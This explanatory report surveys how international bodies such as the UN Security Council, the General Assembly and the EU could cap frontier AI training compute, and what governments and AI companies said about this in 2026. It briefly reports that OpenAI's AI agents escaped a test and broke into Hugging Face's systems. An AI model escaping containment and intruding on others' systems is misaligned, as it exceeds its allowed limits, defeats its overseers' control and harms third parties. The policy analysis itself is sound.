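# How international bodies could decide to restrict frontier AI compute and training

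## What would an international limit on AI training restrict, and what has to be decided?

An international limit on AI training would be a rule, binding on several states, about how much computing power anyone in their territory may use to build an AI model. No such rule exists as of December 2026. Several groups of researchers have drafted one, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems beyond human control before anyone knows how to make them safe. The drafts broadly aim to prevent this, but they differ on much of what a government would have to sign, including what to count and who gives permission.

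### Compute, training runs and frontier models

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. In a training run, developers use an automatic process to adjust the parameters against large amounts of data until the output improves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement, the MIRI draft, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the paper. The paper defines training broadly, as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pre-training, the first long run on a huge dataset, and later adjustments such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to some purpose. A limit on training would not restrict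 inference, such as answering a user's question with a finished model, because inference does not change the parameters.

Training needs data, algorithms and compute, which means computing power and the chips that supply it. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish two easily confused measures in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and its speed serves as a unit, the H100-equivalent, for comparing clusters of different chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would perform 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) in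 about a week. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about two years.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability of its time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to the philosopher Wesley Holliday in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute used to make the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

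### Why the proposals count compute

Developers can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes chips easier to govern. First, outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Second, a government or an owner can shut a user out of a data centre, which is much harder to do with an algorithm once it has circulated. Third, officials can measure and report computing power. Fourth, a few firms dominate the key steps of production, from chip design to the lithography machines that print the circuits. Chips are also easier to govern because they are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and few private individuals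 own that many.

The drafters worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Tests on a finished model come late, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that they miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Most drafts therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals published since 2023, describes the threshold as a first filter for models that may pose a high risk.

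The filter relies on the observation that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The pattern is not guaranteed to continue, and it holds best for general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues point out that a narrow model with dangerous abilities in one specialised field may need little compute. A cap on large training runs would not cover such a model.

### What a limit can restrict

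The most direct limit is a cap on the size of a training run, which in its simplest form bans every run above a certain number of FLOP. Some drafts add a lower threshold, above which a developer needs permission or supervision, so negotiators must agree on both a prohibition threshold and an approval threshold. A cap on runs is hard to check on its own, because inspectors who do not know where the chips are cannot tell how anyone is using them.

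For that reason some drafts also limit clusters, meaning sets of chips in one place or on one fast network. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision, and owners must keep larger sets in facilities that inspectors know about and monitor. The draft sets the limit there because, by the arithmetic above, 16 chips can finish a small run in a week but would need years for a run on the scale that worries the drafters. A developer might try to get around the limit by linking many small sets at different sites, so the draft treats chips as one cluster whenever they share a fast connection or work on the same task.

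A third approach is to restrict the manufacture and sale of chips. Governments can control exports, license buyers or set production quotas. In October 2026 Holliday, the statistician William Fithian and more than twenty other researchers proposed a more drastic version, which Holliday and Fithian explain in Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training requires. The plan is attractive because a few near-monopolists make the hardware, so a government would have few firms to watch. However, a rule about new chips does not cover those already in data centres. Scher and colleagues think monitoring new production alone would be insufficient, because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips.

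Limits on research are the most contentious. Scher and colleagues at MIRI include them because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap left unchanged for two years would end up allowing models that would have needed nine times the permitted compute when the cap was set. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think a narrow ban is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the necessary skills. They may be right, but deciding whether a page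 of mathematics falls under the ban would be much harder for an inspector than counting chips.

### One state, two, a few or all

A single government can restrict its own developers or its exports without other countries' agreement, which is called a unilateral restriction. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips in this way, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction with China over those rules in November 2026.

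A limit that several states adopt together, and owe to one another, is a joint restriction, and arms control offers examples of every size:

- Bilateral: in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as a compute threshold would cap a training run.
- Small group: in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States limited the displacement of their warships, and dozens of large ships went to the breakers.
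- Universal, or nearly so: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left.

The number of countries that sign a limit on compute is a poor guide to how much compute it would cover. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, estimates that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. If those figures are roughly right, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90 percent of the total, while a treaty among all other countries would cover about 10 percent.

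The US and Chinese governments have agreed on a few things about AI, but none of them limits training. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN provides a place to coordinate and national governments write and enforce the obligations.

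The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an exception, with a compute threshold that applies in every member state. The Act places models above the threshold in a category with stricter duties but does not forbid training them. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development.

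### Why act jointly, and why not

The main reason for countries to act jointly is that if only one restricts training, developers elsewhere can continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that a pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, would last only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

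ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a serious reply to the six-month figure. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not follow closely behind American work. Slowing American development would then slow Chinese development too, and the article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. This gives a government some reason to think it could move first without losing its lead, but no assurance that developers abroad would stop at any particular level.

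The main argument against a limit is that countries would lose sovereignty and AI's benefits. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and credited AI with extraordinary prosperity and growth, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections.

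### Six decisions

If several states wanted a joint restriction, agreeing that AI training should have a limit would settle very little. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the task with taxation, where some rules define taxable income, others make employers withhold the tax, and auditors look for cheats. All three parts are needed, because people ignore rules that nobody enforces and may evade them secretly if nobody checks. To apply these parts to AI training, and to settle money and duration as well, states would have to answer six questions.

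1. Where does the limit lie? States need a number and a way of counting towards it. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, for example, so the MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. States must also decide what to do about models that already exist, since their owners could go on training them, and who may move the number as algorithms improve.

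2. Who may train below it? Governments could leave smaller runs free or make developers ask first. If developers must ask, somebody has to hold the power to refuse, whether a national regulator, an international staff or inspectors from particular countries. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would reserve the larger permitted runs for a single international laboratory.

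3. Who checks? Verification, the means by which states make sure that others keep to an agreement, could fall to international inspectors, to each state's own intelligence services, or to both. Whoever does it will want to see data centres, training code and perhaps training data, which companies and armed forces would rather keep to themselves.

4. Who acts on a breach? The possible responses run from an order to pause a training run, through economic sanctions, to the disruption of a project by other states. This question also takes in non-parties, the states that have not joined, because a developer there would owe the agreement nothing.

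5. Who pays? An inspectorate needs a budget, and members have to share it out somehow. The larger cost probably falls elsewhere, on companies that may not build the models they had planned and on countries that would have gained from them.

6. When does it end? States could fix a term, like the ten years in the proposal for inference-only chips. Or they could set a condition. Scher and colleagues suggest several, among them a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), and they expect that the wait could last decades. A condition needs someone to declare that the world has met it, and if that declaration requires every member's consent, one member can keep the limit in force for all the others.

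## Which international bodies could impose such a limit today?

Only the United Nations Security Council could order every country to limit AI training. It has never done so, and the United States, which can veto such an order, opposes international regulation of AI. The UN General Assembly can recommend a limit to all 193 member states but cannot make them adopt it. The European Union can pass laws that bind its 27 members directly. It already has a compute threshold, but this mostly governs the sale of models, not their training. Other international bodies study AI, write voluntary principles or hold meetings.

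### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, even though most have no seat on it.

A Security Council decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against it but not by abstaining. In 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favor and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council). A limit on compute could therefore pass without the votes of the United States or China, as long as neither voted against it.

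The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or communications, or authorise military action under Article 42. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, which leaves the Council a lot of discretion. The Council also has a wide choice of measures. In the 1995 Tadić case, judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could lawfully create a court even though the list does not mention one.

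The Security Council mostly uses Chapter VII against a particular country or in a particular conflict, whereas a compute limit would be a general rule for all states that might last for decades. The Charter's provision for general arms limits, Article 26, is much weaker. Under it, the Council draws up plans for regulating armaments and submits them to UN members, which suggests that the founders expected states to choose whether to accept such limits. A government that opposed a compute cap could make a decent legal argument from this, but it would have to explain why the Council has already imposed general duties on all states, on terrorist financing in 2001 and on weapons of mass destruction in 2004.

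### Resolution 1540 as a model

The closest precedent for a compute limit is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the UN Security Council adopted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. Chatham House, a British policy institute, explained in a briefing that the Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security.

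The resolution has three main requirements. States may not support "non-State actors" who seek such weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that bar those actors from making, possessing or transferring the weapons. They must also control the relevant materials, including by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. A committee of all fifteen Council members collected reports from governments on what they had done. Each state chose its own penalties. According to the United Nations summary of the open debate, the British delegate stressed that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

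A compute resolution could use the same structure. The Council would declare that uncontrolled training of frontier models threatens international peace and require each state to ban training runs on its territory that use more than a set number of FLOP. The duty to account for dangerous materials could become a duty to register AI chips, and the rules on border and export controls would need little change to cover chip smuggling. Governments would write their own laws and report to a committee.

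This would probably be faster than a treaty. Ahlström, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says the Council wanted to fill gaps faster than it could by amending existing treaties, and that negotiations took seven months. Even so, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given AI capability would nearly halve in that time.

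Copying the 2004 resolution's wording would leave a large gap, though. It defines a non-State actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers terrorist groups, but a company that trains a model under a government licence could claim lawful authority, so a state could exempt its developers by licensing them. To close the gap, the Council would have to restrict what states themselves may do or permit. It avoided doing so in 2004, and South Africa complained that the draft ignored the danger from states.

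In 2004, the Council could also rely on existing treaties. Most states had already accepted binding duties under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and two international agencies were checking compliance with some of them. In Resolution 1540, the Council promised not to alter those duties or the agencies' responsibilities. No such treaty covers compute, so the Council's fifteen members would have to choose the threshold, the counting method and the inspectors themselves. The technology for checking compliance is also immature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options, international proposals depend on tools such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliance, which nobody has yet developed to the standard governments would need.

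### Objections to the Council as lawmaker

Many governments accepted the aim of Resolution 1540 but disliked the method. India worried that the Security Council was taking over legislative functions and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. South Africa thought it unjust for the Council to make every UN member change its national laws. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that fifteen states were not a representative body and could not legislate for the world, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). He also complained of "restricted consultations among the five permanent members" before other states saw a draft, according to the Council's meeting record.

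The sponsors replied that the danger was urgent. Britain said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Spain acknowledged that the Council was legislating for everyone and said it should therefore act by consensus. The vote was unanimous, and even Pakistan supported the text.

The case for speed also applies to AI if frontier training is dangerous enough. But the complaint about legitimacy seems stronger for compute than it was for weapons. Most countries had already renounced biological and chemical weapons by 2004, whereas no country has renounced large training runs, and many developing countries are asking for more computing power.

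Akram raised another objection that is harder to answer. The Council could not enforce duties on the five permanent members, he pointed out, because each could veto action against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The problem would be worse for an AI limit, which would mainly restrict the United States and China. They have most of the world's AI computing capacity, and both can block enforcement. The Council could still enforce the limit against a smaller country that tried to catch up, which would make the limit look rather like a way to protect the leaders.

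The veto also affects how a limit would end. If the Council set no expiry date, lifting the limit would take a new decision, which any permanent member could block. A permanent member that expected to gain from the limit could keep it in place against the wishes of the other fourteen members. An expiry date would avoid this, but any permanent member could then veto a renewal.

The Council has become more cautious about general legislation since 2004. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, argues that members learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and have largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade. Wang considers the earlier resolutions binding but a misuse of the Council's powers. Events in 2024 support the claim about caution. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which a treaty has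 banned since 1967. Russia vetoed it, and a Russian counterproposal failed to get nine votes. If the Council could not agree on that, it would surely struggle to restrict a technology that its members are racing to develop.

The Council has also not done the kind of preparatory work that preceded Resolution 1540. It called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace in 1992, twelve years before adopting that resolution. In October 2024, it adopted a statement on technology in general, promising to consider scientific advances more systematically, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a paper on the Council and AI, finds that members have hardly worked out how AI would count as a threat under Article 39, and that the permanent members agree too little to create even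 a dedicated AI committee.

For now, an American veto looks likely. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later he again opposed a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express. The Council might be more useful later. If the United States and China had already agreed on a limit, and the other three permanent members did not object, a resolution could extend it to countries that had not signed. The permanent members followed roughly this order with Resolution 1540, settling a text before they took it to everyone else.

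### The General Assembly

The General Assembly is far more representative than the Security Council because every UN member has one vote. On questions of peace and security, the UN Charter empowers the Assembly only to discuss and recommend, so its resolutions are not binding. Article 11 requires it to refer any such question that needs action to the Council. A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and no state has a veto. The Assembly could therefore call for a limit on training over American and Chinese objections, but both countries could lawfully ignore it.

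The UN General Assembly generally cannot bind its members, but it can require them to help fund the UN. It approves the budget and sets each member's share, and a member that falls two full years behind on payments can lose its vote. In principle, the Assembly could create an office to study AI compute and require every member to help fund it, but the office would need a government's permission to inspect a data centre.

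The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and invite states to sign. It did this in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after India had blocked the text in a negotiating conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly could adopt a treaty on compute in the same way, but the treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The test ban is still not in force thirty years later, because several of the countries whose ratification it requires have withheld it.

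### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members set both bodies' terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on particular themes.

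The Panel could assess the evidence that training compute predicts dangerous capabilities, or estimate how fast a fixed threshold would go out of date. Because its role is "non-prescriptive", it could not tell governments to ban training runs above a given size. It also has no inspectors and no right to demand information from companies. Its figures might still help negotiators because no single government would have produced them, particularly if the United States and China distrusted each other's figures.

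The Panel presented its first report at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026 and released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September, according to ITWeb.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that lasts up to two days. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary at the end. The resolution does not give participants a vote on rules. More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the civil-society project CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE lists the recurring themes as unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Slowing the largest training runs is not among them, and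 the summary includes calls for more investment in computing power. This is unsurprising, since most of the countries at the meeting have no frontier developers and worry more about being left behind.

The Panel and the Dialogue must keep to civilian matters, which would make it hard to build a compute limit on them. A developer can train a general-purpose model and later sell it to a bank or an army, so the purpose of a training run is often unclear while it is under way. A limit that excluded military training would also be easy to evade, because a government could call a project military. Both bodies also have few resources. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing funds, and states and private donors may add voluntary contributions.

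These two UN bodies could take on a larger role. Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to use them to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The second Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on shared priorities before its work feeds into a wider UN review of digital policy. The Assembly can then reconsider the terms of both bodies. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped create them, says he expects that chance to come in 2027 or 2028. He doubts much will change before then, and thinks any UN role beyond frank discussion depends on persuading the US government.

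### The G7, G20, OECD and AI safety institutes

Smaller groups of governments can coordinate policy on AI, but none has adopted a binding limit on training. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the larger G20, which includes China and India, cannot make laws, so their leaders' agreements take effect only if each government acts on them at home. The G7's discussions in 2026 covered child safety, supply chains and the sharing of information about AI incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China, can make decisions that bind its members when none of them objects, but it chose a non-binding recommendation for its AI Principles of 2019. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety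 institutes, which are government offices that test AI models, in 2024. The institutes compare methods and sometimes test models jointly, but the network cannot license or stop a training run, and China did not join it.

### The European Union

The European Union differs from all these bodies because its laws apply directly in the member states. The stricter duties in its AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about twenty years to do that much computation, and 10,000 would take about twelve days. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

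The European Commission, the EU's executive, has some discretion over the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. It can change the threshold as technology improves, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

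Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

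These powers mostly do not cover training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act does not require permission to start a training run of any size. The Commission's orders under Article 93 can concern compliance, risk reduction and market access, but the article gives it no explicit power to halt a run. The Act would probably not apply to a company that trained a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP in Texas, used it only for internal research and sold nothing based on it in Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

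The EU's AI Act touches training at a few points. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold. The Act's preamble notes that developers can know this before training ends, because they allocate the compute in advance, so the Commission may hear about a large run while it is still going on. The duty to reduce risks in Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. It is not clear how this fits with the exclusion in Article 2, and a company that the Commission fined for its conduct during training could reasonably challenge the fine in the EU's courts. A developer that wants European customers still has some reason to take care during training, because it could lose money if the Commission later bars the model from the market.

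The EU could go further by amending the AI Act. A Commission proposal to ban large training runs would normally need a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments that voted against the ban would still have to apply it. The ban would directly prevent only a small share of large runs because the EU has so little of the world's AI computing capacity. It would probably not cover military projects, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

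## What have governments and AI companies said about a joint limit?

Many governments and the heads of the largest AI companies say they want international cooperation on AI safety, but few have asked for a limit on training. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, speakers wanted common safety tests and ways to report accidents, and one wanted slower development. Press accounts of the meeting record no request for a cap on compute. The United States rejected any global scheme. It has since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI with China, but the preparatory talks left out controls on chips.

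These requests would affect a developer very differently. A company could run the same tests as its rivals and report every accident while still training a model of any size. Slowing down would delay its work, but it could promise to slow down without agreeing to a numerical limit. Only a cap would prohibit training runs above a set size.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France called a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety risks while it held the Council's presidency, after a summer of accidents. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the session as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

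Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should shape them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The weapons agreements would ban a use of AI without limiting the size of training runs. Of his proposals, verification comes closest to what a compute limit would need, but governments could also use it just to check that companies had run their tests.

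Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice about speed. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get government permission. A licensing system could use a compute threshold or tests of what a model can do to decide who needs a licence.

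Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council a reason to be careful with restrictions. The Indian Express reported that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models came with more restrictions. His example shows that a rule meant to make AI safer can make defense harder, but it is not direct evidence against a cap on training, because those restrictions concerned what a finished model will do for its users.

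The governments were mostly vaguer than the companies. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked countries to give development and security equal importance, none of which would require China to slow its developers.

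Kratsios, the White House adviser, was the clearest, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", Anews reported. He argued that American developers were already advancing safely, so there was no reason to pause them or constrain them through new global bodies. He thought governments should build their own expertise and share good practice.

### What the companies have offered

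Eleven days before the meeting, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, according to Stokel-Walker, he asks AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), from the news agency ANI, describes the three steps in the essay: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise slows a company down. Industry coordination would, but it depends on rivals agreeing, and competition law may be an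 obstacle because competitors generally may not agree to hold back products. This gives the companies a fairly good reason to want governments involved.

A limit on pace, unlike a cap, would restrict how quickly the largest training run or the ability of the best model may grow. Governments could combine the two with a compute threshold that rises on a fixed schedule, but they would have to agree on a rate as well as a starting threshold.

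On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor might find that a company had broken its own safety rules, but those rules could allow a training run of any size.

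### Guterres and the smaller states

UN Secretary-General Guterres has come closer than most governments to asking for a slowdown. In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control.

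Guterres gave more detail at a Security Council debate on 24 November. He asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier systems, and for a multilateral framework for managing those risks under independent oversight. According to Xinhua, he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments held the makers to account. Regulators in all three industries can refuse permission, so the comparison suggests something stronger than voluntary standards.

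In the same speech, he was more definite about weapons, urging states to start negotiating a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. For frontier models he asked only for a "framework", which could be voluntary, and he is not known to have proposed a limit on compute.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, thought the week's appeals lacked practical measures. He wants governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. He would also halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even these demands fall short of a joint cap, because he addresses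 them to each country separately and the halt would depend on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute it used.

The table compares the positions. A dash means that press reports record none.

| Speaker | Standards or rules | Incident reporting | Slowing down | Cap on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Common testing standards | Better disclosure | Supports in principle | – |
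| Amodei (Anthropic) | Common testing standards | International system | Supports | – |
| Bengio (UN panel) | Licences for frontier AI | – | Supports | – |
| Barrot (France) | International framework | – | – | – |
| Miliband (Britain) | Role for governments, no details | – | – | – |
| Fu Cong (China) | Better regulation | Emergency response | – | – |
| Kratsios (United States) | National rules, shared good practice | With China only | Opposes a pause | Opposes any global scheme |
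| Guterres (UN) | Common baselines, independent oversight | – | "Responsible pacing" | – |

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls.

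The two presidents approved a version of this in Washington later that week. They agreed on a channel for urgent messages about incidents and a separate dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

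It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. Before travelling to China in November, Bessent said the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, and Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

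The two countries also created a Board of Trade in 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. By contrast, neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes reported a formal session of the AI dialogue in their coverage of the Shenzhen summit. The presidents' conversation may have counted as the promised exchange, or the officials may have met without announcing it.

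Even a successful dialogue would fall well short of a cap. Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

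### The American objection

The US objects to a joint limit partly because of who would decide. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same. An international body that could refuse a training run in Texas would take that decision away from people American voters can remove.

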